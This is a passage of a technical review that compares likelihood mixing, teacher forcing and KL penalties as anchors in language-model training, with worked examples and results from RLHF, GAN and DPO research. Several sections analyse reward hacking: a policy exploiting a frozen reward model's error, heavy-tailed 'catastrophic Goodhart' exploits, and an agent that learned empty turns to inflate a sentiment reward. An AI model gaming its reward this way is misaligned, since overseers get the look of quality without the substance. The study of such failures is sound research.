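Learning the reward from samples is harder. Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with a version whose discriminator judges whole sequences of actions, giving each method 50 expert demonstrations on simulated robots. On the Half-Cheetah task, AIRL scored 1,840, slightly above the expert's 1,811, while the whole-sequence version scored −671. They found that a discriminator trained on whole sequences easily overfits. The KL penalty avoids this because it doesn't have to be learned, and its per-token terms add up exactly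 to the log-ratio for the whole text.

Fu and colleagues criticize this kind of reward because it encourages the policy to mimic the expert, and so fails when the environment changes and the expert's actions no longer work. In one of their tests, a four-legged robot had to keep moving after they disabled two of its legs. The KL penalty in RLHF, by contrast, is meant to make the policy mimic the reference policy. Without any other reward, the best policy under the penalty is the reference policy itself, so training would change nothing. RLHF needs the penalty only because it also has a reward that pulls the policy away from the reference.

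### The ratio and its logarithm

The log-ratio gives the reverse KL, while the ratio itself gives the forward KL. MaliGAN uses this second fact when it weights its samples by D/(1 − D). *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), on training models to reason, treats both as members of one family of divergences between the policy and a target distribution. With p as the target, the family's rewards at its two ends are:

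- reverse KL: log [p(x) / π(x)]
- forward KL: p(x) / π(x) − 1

(The 1 acts as a baseline.) The two rewards differ most for texts that one distribution contains and the other doesn't.

Suppose first that real text consists of sentences A and B in equal parts, but the generator has almost stopped writing B and produces it only once in 1,000 texts. The ratio for B is 500, and its logarithm is 6.2. With one adjustable number per sentence, as in the earlier examples, the gradient of the forward KL pushes B up by 0.499. The gradient of the reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.007, about 70 times less, because B's reward is weighted by the probability that the generator writes B.

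Teacher forcing suits a generator that has drifted from the data partly because an MLE step takes B directly from the dataset, however rarely the generator produces it. The KL penalty can recover B only through the generator's own samples, and a typical batch may not contain it.

The KL penalty is the stronger safeguard against text that is missing from the data. As p(x) approaches zero, the forward-KL reward falls toward −1, while the reverse-KL reward falls without limit. Under likelihood mixing, the model can therefore put a lot of probability on such text if an error in the task reward outweighs the capped penalty.

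### An exploit under a frozen reward

In a small example, sentences A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of real text, and a reward model scores each of them 0.5. A fourth string, X, never occurs in real text, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 1. Because the reward model is frozen, this error remains, whereas retraining a discriminator might correct it.

Under likelihood mixing, the generator maximises its average reward plus λ times the log-likelihood of the data. Let m be the total probability of A, B and C. Their scores are equal, so the best way to divide m among them is in the proportions of the data. The objective is then

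0.5m + (1 − m) + λ log m + constant

Its derivative is −0.5 + λ/m, which is zero at m = λ/0.5. With λ = 0.1, the three real sentences share 20% of the probability (10%, 6% and 4%), and X gets the other 80%. In general, X gets 1 − λ/gap, where the gap is how much higher X scores than the real sentences, or nothing if λ is at least as large as the gap.

The likelihood term does not include the probability of X, so mixing penalises X only through the probability that X takes away from real sentences. It would penalise a good new sentence just as much. Cutting the real sentences to a fifth of their usual share lowers the objective by 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16, while moving to X raises the average reward by 0.4.

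For the KL penalty, let the reference policy match the data, except that it gives X a probability of one in a million. By the closed-form optimum, the ratio of X to the three real sentences is

10⁻⁶ × exp((1 − 0.5)/β)

At β = 0.1, the exponential is about 148, so X gets 0.015% of the probability. At β = 0.03, it is about 17 million, and X gets 95%. The change happens over a narrow range. X reaches half of the probability at β = 0.5 / log(10⁶), or about 0.036, where the penalty for always writing X equals the extra reward.

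The two results would differ even if X were as rare in real text as it is under the reference policy. If real text contained X once in a million sentences, likelihood mixing with λ = 0.1 would still give X a probability of about 80%. A policy that writes X 80% of the time has a forward KL from the reference policy of 1.6 nats, but a reverse KL of 10.6 nats. Limiting the reverse KL to 1.6 nats would keep the probability of X to about 15% at most.

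### A real sentence with a low score

Now remove X and give C a score of 0, while A and B keep their 0.5. The best probabilities under likelihood mixing are again λp(x) / (K − R(x)) for some constant K, and with λ = 0.1 they add up to one if

0.08 / (K − 0.5) + 0.02 / K = 1

or K² − 0.6K + 0.01 = 0. The root that gives positive probabilities is K ≈ 0.583, and C gets 0.02/0.583, or 3.4%.

Under the KL penalty with β = 0.1, A and B together have a weight of 0.8 × exp(5), or 118.7, and C has a weight of 0.2. So C gets 0.2/118.9, or 0.17%, which is a twentieth of its share under mixing.

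The table shows both cases for several anchor strengths. The first column is λ for mixing and β for the KL penalty, both in units of reward per nat.

| λ or β | X, mixing | X, KL penalty | C, mixing | C, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.0003% | 11% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.015% | 3.4% | 0.17% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.001% |
| 0.03 | 94% | 95% | 1.1% | 0.000001% |

When λ is small, C's share under mixing falls roughly in proportion to λ, but under the KL penalty it falls exponentially as β decreases. A policy that never writes C has an infinite forward KL, but its reverse KL is only log (1/0.8), about 0.22 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for dropping C is 0.022.

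The KL penalty therefore prevents exploits better, while likelihood mixing preserves coverage better, though both advantages have limits. The KL penalty works against X because the reference policy almost never writes it. If the reference policy wrote X 1% of the time, the trained policy would write it 60% of the time at β = 0.1. This is consistent with the carbon-heavy molecules that Jaques and colleagues got despite their penalty.

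Coverage isn't always desirable either. Mixing preserves C whether it is a good sentence that the reward model scores too low or an insult that is common in the data. The KL penalty removes the insult more thoroughly.

These figures also describe the end of training, which a real run may never reach. A policy that starts by giving X a probability of one in a million has to sample it before the reward can reinforce it. But a large model may have many such strings, and the policy needs to sample only one.

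### Forward KL to a reference policy

Because of this trade-off, several researchers have added a forward-KL penalty to RLHF or reasoning training. They usually measure it from the reference policy, as KL(π_ref || π), instead of from real text. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to MLE on samples from the reference policy, so the penalty is a form of likelihood mixing that uses those samples in place of human-written text.

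*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the best policy under this penalty as

π(x) = π_ref(x) / [γ (Z̃ − R(x))]

where 1/γ is the strength of the penalty and Z̃ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the mixing formula again, with π_ref in place of p and 1/γ in place of λ. Most theory of RLHF has dealt with the reverse KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends it to a wide family called f-divergences. Each of these averages a convex function f of the ratio π(x)/π_ref(x) over the reference policy's texts, so f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL.

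The forward KL becomes infinite if the policy drops a mode of the target distribution, while the reverse KL gives a finite penalty for collapsing to one mode, such as the log 2 in the earlier example of a model that writes only one of two sentences. Some arguments for the forward KL overstate this difference. *TMPO* (2026), a method for aligning image generators, is right about the forward KL but wrongly states that the policy can collapse to one mode without penalty under the reverse KL.

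*TMPO* also derives a guarantee of diversity from Pinsker's inequality. If the forward KL is below δ, no probability is off by more than √(δ/2). The same inequality holds for the reverse KL, because the difference between two probabilities doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. The two directions therefore give the same bound when the divergence is small, but they differ when it is large or when a text is rare. At δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.1, which would allow a sentence's probability to fall from 5% to zero. The forward KL prevents this independently of the bound, by becoming infinite.

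### Diversity in reasoning models

The most detailed experiments are on reasoning models, which solve a problem on the first try more often after reinforcement learning, but sometimes solve fewer problems than before when given many tries. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this loss to the reverse KL and proposes the forward KL as a remedy.

Their method sorts the training questions before reinforcement learning starts. The starting model answers each question eight times. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, questions with at least six correct answers count as mastered, and this was the case for 2,248 of 8,958 questions about databases. The others are for exploration. Training then combines two losses:

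1. On exploration questions, the policy learns from the reward alone, with no KL term.
2. On mastered questions, it minimises the forward KL from the starting model, using a stored correct answer to each question.

The second loss is MLE on the model's own correct answers. The program generates these answers in advance, so it doesn't need to keep the reference policy in memory during training. Li and colleagues compare this to experience replay, in which a learner keeps practising on stored examples to avoid forgetting them.

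They trained the Llama model on a dataset called Bird to write database queries, then tested it on Bird, a second database dataset, Spider, and mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, either with a single answer or in at least one of several tries. The mathematics column averages several test sets, with 8 to 64 tries per problem.

| Training | Bird, 1 answer | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, 1 answer | Spider, 16 tries | Mathematics |
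|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a KL term | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Bird, the forward and reverse KL are practically tied, and both lose less than GRPO without a KL term. The forward KL is clearly better on tasks the model did not train on, especially mathematics, where the reverse KL did worse than no penalty. The forward KL had a smaller advantage in a Qwen model trained on mathematics, where the average with many tries was 70.4, compared with 68.0 for the reverse KL.

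This comparison changes the data as well as the direction of the KL. The forward KL applies only to correct answers to mastered questions, while the reverse KL applies to the exploration questions. Practising correct answers to mastered questions might preserve old skills with either divergence.

The runs with α-divergences, which lie between forward and reverse KL, are a cleaner test because they use the same mastered questions. As the divergence moved towards the forward KL, the share of Spider problems solved within 16 tries rose from 80.1% to 82.5%, 83.6% and 85.7%. Bird showed the same trend, from 69.1% to 71.6%. The mathematics average did not rise steadily, but it was also highest at the forward KL. These runs support the claim that the direction of the KL matters, though the effect is smaller than the main comparison suggests.

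In another experiment, Li and colleagues built a model that could write database queries in five styles, and counted the styles in 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with the reverse KL, most answers were in a single style, whereas with the forward KL the model still used several.

They attribute this to the reverse KL, which they say forces the policy towards a single solution. But under the closed-form optimum, the policy should keep all five equally accurate styles.

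A weak penalty is a more likely cause. The main database runs used a reverse KL coefficient of 0.01. With that coefficient, if one style were correct five percentage points more often than another, the optimal policy would multiply its odds relative to the other by exp(0.05/0.01), or about 148, though this figure is rough because GRPO rescales its rewards. Chance also plays a part, because a style that happens to do well early is sampled and reinforced more, and a weak penalty does little to reverse this. Li and colleagues tried stronger penalties, but with coefficients above 0.02 the model learned no better than one trained without a KL term.

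### The cost of coverage

Other experiments favour the reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that it worked better than the forward KL on mathematics with a small Qwen model. The paper suggests that the forward KL keeps the policy's entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports steadier learning with the forward KL but lower final performance, probably because the policy explores less. The second test is less relevant to anchors, because it changed the direction of the KL to the policy that had generated the latest answers, which limits the size of each update. The penalty towards the reference policy was a separate term.

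These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who apply no KL term to the difficult questions. They also tried anchoring the model on every question with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two models with their average. The model then solved 76.6% of Bird problems within 16 tries, more than the starting model, but only 57.4% with a single answer, less than plain GRPO. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* describes the same trade-off: the forward KL preserves more of the original diversity but loses some precision. The forward KL seems to do little harm where the model already answers well, and more where it still has to change.

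These reasoning experiments don't test the forward KL against an exploit like X, because a program that checks answers makes few mistakes of that kind. With a learned reward model, a policy anchored only by the forward KL could give most of its probability to such a string while still covering everything the reference policy writes.

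## Differences in the reward and in the goal

A frozen reward model goes on overrating the string X for as long as training lasts, while retraining can correct the same error in a discriminator. So the comparison between the two anchors depends on the rest of the training setup as well as on the direction of the KL. The case for treating them as the same safeguard rests on three claims:

1. Both settings train a text model on a learned reward that is unreliable far from real text.
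2. Both anchors prevent the same failure.
3. Both anchors stand in the same relation to the goal of training.

All three are plausible, but none of them holds without qualification.

### Retrained discriminators and frozen reward models

Discriminators and reward models both learn from a limited sample of text, and both can give badly wrong scores to anything unlike that sample. They differ in how long the error lasts. In the example, the generator ended up writing X 80% of the time under likelihood mixing with λ = 0.1, and the real sentences A, B and C 10%, 6% and 4% of the time. With a frozen reward model, training ends there. Suppose instead that a discriminator supplies the reward and now retrains until it is ideal for this generator:

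D(X) = 0 / (0 + 0.8) = 0

D(A) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

B and C also score 0.83, because the generator writes every real sentence at a fifth of its rate in the data. X no longer receives any reward. If the generator trains to its optimum against these new scores, it stops writing X and returns to writing A, B and C in the same proportions as the data.

The correction may not last, though. Once the generator stops writing X, the formula for D(X) becomes 0/0, so nothing determines the score. A discriminator that trains only on the latest samples, like SeqGAN's, may drift back to a high score for X, and the generator may then find X again. This would be a version of the cycling that Goodfellow's tutorial shows on toy data. Keeping old samples of X in the discriminator's training set would prevent this return to X. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) accordingly treats GANs with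 game theory and RLHF as a problem of KL-regularised control.

Developers don't always keep the reward model frozen. In iterated RLHF, they collect new judgements on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the judgements from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, perhaps for the same reason that old samples would help a discriminator. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was also robust, whereas policies that built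 on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A GAN's generator also builds on earlier rounds, since it always continues from its latest weights.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, replace the reward model with a discriminator, which they retrain in alternation with the language model. They expect this to reduce errors on unfamiliar text, because half of the discriminator's training data is newly generated by the language model.

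The two kinds of reward therefore differ only in degree, but the difference is large. SeqGAN's discriminator retrains after one or a few generator steps, and its labels require no human work because each text's source is already known. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 policy steps per round, and outside a simulation each round would need new human judgements.

Retraining also corrects only errors that appear in the samples, and a strong KL penalty makes the underlying error harder to find because it keeps the exploit rare. Wolf and colleagues collected judgements on two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. With β = 0.1, the policy in the example writes X 0.015% of the time, so 2,000 answers would contain X 0.3 times on average, and the judges would probably never see it. With β = 0.03, they would see it in 95% of the answers.

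### Signal loss against over-optimisation

Language GANs needed an anchor mainly because the training signal could disappear, which is how Li and colleagues explained the breakdown of their chatbot. In the example, after the discriminator is retrained, a generator that wrote only X would score 0 on every sample and have no better sample to learn from. With likelihood mixing, the generator still writes real sentences 20% of the time. These score 0.83 while X scores 0, so REINFORCE can shift probability from X to the real sentences.

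In RLHF, the score is more often too easy to raise. Without the KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' model easily found a signal to learn from, but following it produced gibberish. A frozen reward model doesn't get better at rejecting the policy's answers, so the scores don't all fall towards zero during training.

RLHF may still need protection against signal loss, but that protection would come from starting with a supervised model, not from the KL penalty. People would have no consistent preference between two strings of random tokens from an untrained policy, so a reward model trained on such comparisons would learn to score them equally. A reward model trained only on fluent answers would not help either, because the random strings would be unlike anything in its training data. A supervised starting model avoids both problems. This is an inference from how reward models learn, and running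 RLHF from an untrained model could test it. The dependence on the starting model is easier to see in reasoning training. In GRPO, a group in which every answer is wrong produces no reward signal, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it.

Likelihood pretraining corresponds most closely to the supervised starting point of RLHF. The closest GAN counterpart to the KL penalty is retraining the discriminator, which lowers the reward for text that the generator writes too often. This is consistent with the algebra, since the penalty equals the log-odds of an ideal discriminator that distinguishes the policy's text from the reference policy's.

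The two failures are alike in that the model reaches text for which the score is no guide to quality, but the scores are uninformative in different ways. In a language GAN, the discriminator can give all of the generator's text the same score, and the generator then needs examples of better text, which teacher forcing supplies. In RLHF, the reward model can score bad text highly. More examples don't remove the incentive to produce that text, so the policy needs a limit on how much it can gain from the error.

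### Reward errors that defeat the KL penalty

Even against over-optimisation, the KL penalty works only for some kinds of reward error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and show that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed over the reference policy's answers, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the reference policy.

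The proof generalises the earlier example of an exploit used once in 10,000 answers. With probability c/t, the policy produces answers that score above t, and otherwise it copies the reference policy. These rare answers add about c or more to the average reward, however large t is. The table uses c = 5 and compares a heavy tail, where the reference policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, with a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ.

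| t | Share of answers above t | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0001 nats | 5.0 nats |

If the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same reward with less and less KL divergence from the reference policy by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. It then answers almost always as the reference policy would. If only the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, the extra reward brings no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the tail is light, limiting the KL divergence also limits the reward.

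The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL distance would more likely grow together, which might still improve quality. An upper limit on the reward also rules out the failure. SeqGAN's scores lie between 0 and 1, so its generator could gain little from a one-in-a-million exploit, but MaliGAN's weights have no such limit.

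Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation in practice, so at least one of these assumptions must fail. Kwa and colleagues suspect it is independence. For example, a reward model might be accurate for very good and very bad answers but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, yet the very highest scores would go mostly to mediocre answers.

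To see which kind of tail real reward models have, "Catastrophic Goodhart" used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that a model writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed worse exploits. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the reward model's errors are light-tailed.

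### Mode collapse despite the penalty

Korbak and colleagues present the KL penalty as what gives RLHF a varied optimum. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same closed form to show that this optimum often isn't varied at the settings people use. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other.

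When two answers differ in both reward and familiarity, only one value of β makes them equally likely:

β = [R(x₂) − R(x₁)] / [log π_ref(x₁) − log π_ref(x₂)]

In one of their simulations, the more familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The optimal policy gives the two answers equal probability at β ≈ 0.13. The familiar answer is more likely above that value, and the rarer one is more likely below it. Both keep substantial probability only in a narrow range of β, so the choice of β mostly determines which answer the policy produces.

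Equal rewards, as for correct answers in mathematics, preserve the original proportions at any β, so a correct solution that the reference policy rarely writes stays rare relative to the common one. GX-Chen and colleagues change this by adjusting the reward of every answer above a quality threshold. Let z be the good answer that the reference policy writes most often. Every good answer x then gets the reward

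R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(x)]

In the closed form, π_ref(x) cancels, and all good answers become equally likely.

They tested this by training a language model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. With the adjusted reward, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. This supports the method. However, the closed form doesn't fully explain the collapse, because with equal rewards the optimum would not eliminate the rarer number. Chance differences between early samples probably contributed, as they may have with the five styles of database query.

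On open-ended chat, the best version of the method averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.0 for GRPO. It also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model that was not used in its training. It showed no improvement over GRPO on a measure based on the meaning of the answers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that if the reference policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy. Both results follow from the same formula, but they use different definitions of collapse. The proof only rules out probabilities of exactly zero, and an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will still never be sampled in practice.

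Papers also disagree about what causes the collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the reverse KL and instead trains the policy with an approximation to the forward KL from a reward-weighted target. But covering the whole target helps only if the target is varied, and the number experiment also produced collapse with a forward-KL penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that penalties based on the reverse KL, the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence all fail when rewards differ, the last two because large rewards outweigh them.

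*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing the average reward, a cause that the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the policy's probability of writing that answer. If each update treats this probability as a constant, the method is MaliGAN's reweighting with the reward in place of p(x), and the policy learns to write answers with probabilities proportional to their rewards.

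### What the anchor costs at the goal

The likelihood term and the KL penalty also differ in whether they conflict with the goal of training. An ideal GAN generator would match the distribution of real text exactly. MLE has the same optimum, so the likelihood term doesn't pull the generator away from it. In RLHF, developers want to change the starting model, but the KL penalty is smallest when the model stays the same.

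The closed form shows how much the penalty reduces the reward. As 1/β increases, the average reward of the best policy rises at a rate equal to the variance of its scores, so a stronger penalty lowers the average reward unless all the policy's answers score the same. In the three-sentence example, the reference policy's average reward is 0.533 and the highest possible average is 0.6. At β = 0.1, the best policy averages 0.558, so the penalty prevents more than half of the possible gain.

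If the last part of the gain in reward comes from the reward model's errors, giving it up does no harm. But a KL penalty strong enough to prevent that gain also prevents some real improvement.

For one particular reward, the cost disappears. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the reward can measure how far the reference policy is from a desired distribution q:

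R(x) = β log [q(x) / π_ref(x)]

The reference probabilities then cancel in the closed form, and the best policy is exactly q. Suppose the reference policy assigns 80% probability to A and 20% to B, while q assigns 50% to each. With β = 1, A gets a reward of −0.47 and B gets 0.92. Multiplying each output's reference probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.5 for both.

If q is the distribution of real text, the log-odds of an ideal discriminator between real text and the reference policy's output equal this reward. A developer could train the discriminator once, freeze it, and use it with a KL penalty at β = 1, and the best policy would match the data. So the KL penalty need not conflict with the goal of training. It does in ordinary RLHF because the reward measures which answers people prefer, not how often a good model should give each one.

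Builders of language GANs did not always want to match the data. Li and colleagues wanted to produce replies that no one could distinguish from human ones. But human replies are often dull, so the team dropped very short ones from the training data and reduced the learning rate on generic ones. Teacher forcing then held the generator near this edited data, much as a supervised reference policy holds an RLHF policy near selected example answers.

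### Data or a model as the anchor's target

Teacher forcing compares the generator with text that people wrote, while the KL penalty compares the policy with a reference policy, a model that learned from such text imperfectly. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference policy and still write text that people wouldn't. Suppose people never write X, the reference policy writes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches people, and the trained policy copies the reference policy exactly. The trained policy's KL distance from the reference policy is 0, and the forward KL from people to the reference policy is about 0.01, but the reverse KL from the trained policy to people is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove the general point with a similar case in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. MLE mainly penalizes the reference policy for omitting real text, so the reference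 policy still writes some text that people wouldn't, and the KL penalty doesn't discourage the trained policy from copying it.

They also argue that better prediction would not solve the problem. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out that people would start following some simple rule, including one that happens to maximise the reward. A policy that adopts that rule incurs only a limited, one-time KL penalty, even if no person would ever follow the rule, and more training data increases the penalty only extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run, so its relevance to language models is an empirical question.

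Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral playing the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an empty reply counted as neutral, at 0.5. A fixed penalty was hard to tune because the agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or never learned anything. They therefore set a strict limit on the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral, of 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

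With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to leave its turns empty. The first few empty turns used most of the budget. After those, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to more empty turns, so continuing the pattern added almost nothing to the KL distance. The agent also switched to single line spacing, which fit more turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it produced empty turns less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated conversations with the original model above those with the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and above those with the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Longer conversations under the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty turns, so a low KL distance per token did not prevent this behavior.

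Cohen and colleagues note that a KL budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. They could not measure its distance from real teachers, because nobody knows how likely people are to write a given text. Teacher forcing on real conversations might not have prevented the silence either, since it is a weaker safeguard against invented text than the KL penalty.

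A reference policy can be too permissive to prevent exploits, but it can also be so certain that the KL term penalizes reasonable alternatives. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied policies for continuous actions, varying the spread of the reference policy's actions while keeping their average the same. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded and training became unstable.

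Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that the action has under any model that remains plausible given the data. If three plausible models give X probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, X gets zero. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. As long as the true description of human behaviour is among the plausible models, a policy's KL distance from this reference is at least as large as its KL distance from human behaviour, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute this reference policy for a large language model.

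## Likelihood terms used alongside a KL penalty

Several systems use both a KL penalty and a likelihood term, so the penalty did not simply replace likelihood mixing. The best documented is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

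Ouyang and colleagues followed the usual steps of RLHF, with a KL penalty towards the supervised model. People liked the resulting models, but the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. The team called this loss an alignment tax and worried that it would give developers a reason to use less aligned models. To reduce it, they added the log-likelihood of texts from GPT-3's pretraining data. This variant, PPO-ptx, maximises

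Σₓ π(x) [R(x) − β log (π(x) / π_ref(x))] + γ Σₓ p_pre(x) log π(x)

where p_pre is the distribution of pretraining text. They set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining texts for every answer the policy wrote. (The 27.8 isn't comparable with the 0.0016 that Paulus, Xiong and Socher used for summaries, because the losses are on different scales.)

The table gives results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few solved examples. Higher is better throughout.

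| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance, but not on every benchmark. On DROP, without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and PPO-ptx only 15.2.

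Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could be a simpler alternative to the pretraining term in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Without that term, they raised the KL coefficient β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, but performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining term, any coefficient γ of 20 or more restored performance on both benchmarks, and some of these values did so with little loss of reward. The choice of reference policy doesn't explain the difference, because results were similar with GPT-3 as the reference.

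A likelier explanation is that the penalty compares the two models only on the policy's answers to the training prompts. Most of these prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who mainly wanted help with writing and brainstorming. A policy could answer them exactly as GPT-3 would, making the penalty zero for any β, and still have lost the ability to answer questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues likewise conclude that the pretraining data is critical. However, their comparison changes both the text and the direction of the KL, so separating the two effects would require a run that measured the reverse KL on pretraining text.

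The KL penalty was also still needed when the pretraining likelihood term was in place. Human ratings were poor at KL coefficients of β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. This fits the different failures that the two KL directions prevent. The pretraining term protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure, while the KL penalty limits what the policy can gain from the reward model's errors.

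The pretraining term also seems to have made training more stable, as teacher forcing did in some language GANs. Without it, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, and models trained with it were less sensitive to the learning rate. But it did not keep the policy from drifting in longer training. When the team doubled the training length, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and slowly fell below them.

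Likelihood training preserves whatever the data contains, including falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 model answered truthfully 31% of the time. PPO raised this to 55%, but with PPO-ptx, which adds a pretraining term, it was only 30%. For the largest models, the rate was 76% with PPO and 71% with PPO-ptx. Adding this term hardly changed people's overall preferences.

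### Falling probabilities in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common alternative to RLHF that needs neither a reward model nor, in its standard form, any sampling. It learns from a fixed set of answer pairs in which people preferred one answer, a, to another, b. The method starts from the closed-form optimum, under which the reward equals β log [π(x) / π_ref(x)] + β log Z. DPO also assumes that people prefer a to b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The β log Z terms cancel in the difference, which leaves the loss

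−log σ( β log [π(a) / π_ref(a)] − β log [π(b) / π_ref(b)] )

As Lambert notes, this loss falls whenever the policy shifts more towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one. Both answers can become less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a minimal example in which the reference policy outputs answers a and b 45% of the time each and answer c 10% of the time. Answer c is the worst of the three, but the data consist of a single pair, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is smallest when the policy never outputs b, however it divides its probability between a and c. A policy that outputs a and c equally often therefore has the same loss as one that always outputs a.

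This shows that a can lose probability, but not why it would. If each answer had its own adjustable number, every small DPO step would make a more likely. In a neural network, however, different answers share weights. Suppose that one weight, w, controls exclamation marks, and that a contains one, b contains two and c none. The probabilities are then proportional to 0.45eʷ, 0.45e²ʷ and 0.1. Lowering w separates a from b, so DPO keeps lowering it:

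| w | a | b | c | Ratio of a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1 |
| −1 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.7 |
| −2 | 36% | 5% | 59% | 7.4 |
| −3 | 18% | 1% | 81% | 20 |

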